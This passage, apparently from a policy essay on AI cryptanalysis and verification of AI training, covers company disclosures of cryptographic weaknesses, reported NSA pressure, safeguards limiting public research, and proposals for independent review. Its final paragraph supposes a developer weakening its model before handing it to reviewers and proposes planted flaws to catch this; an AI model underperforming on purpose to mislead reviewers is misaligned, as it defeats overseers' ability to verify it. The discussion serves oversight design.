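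Access to AI cryptanalysts is already unequal. In a joint statement published on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

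Designers of verification protocols therefore know that some widely used cryptography is weaker than people thought, but they don't know which. They can still reduce their exposure, for example by choosing a post-quantum scheme for the digital signatures that hardware attestation depends on, without waiting for details. Other states may find the statement harder to accept, because the US government knows about weaknesses that they would have to look for on their own.

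The government may also have tried to restrict the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and leave further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request from the administration but does not establish whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

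Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. This makes sense for systems that nobody can replace quickly, but similar safeguards already obstruct public research. Safeguards prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, even though most of the benchmark's schemes had lost their competitions. They had access to Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with Anthropic researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

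So reviewers of a verification protocol may need permission from the companies whose training it is meant to check. Such a company could use a model that nobody else has to search the protocol for flaws, and not report any it finds. There is no sign that either company has done this. Both reported the December weaknesses to the government, and Anthropic told Hawk's designers about its attack the month before publishing it. But a regulator cannot tell whether a company has withheld a flaw.

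Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, want cryptanalysis to rely on open models that anyone can run and inspect. Open models still lag. GLM-5.2, the only open model in the benchmark, broke at least one version of 24 Tier 2 schemes, compared with 61 for Mythos 5. Better open models would also help cheaters, but a major state that wants to cheat can probably get strong models anyway, while independent reviewers often cannot.

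A regulator could require each developer, as a condition of using the protocol, to let outside reviewers test the protocol with the developer's strongest internal model. The reviewers would run the model without its usual safeguards, but in a secure facility, and would repeat the test with every major new model. A developer might weaken its model before handing it over, so the reviewers could plant flaws for the model to find and compare its results with those of a competitor's model.
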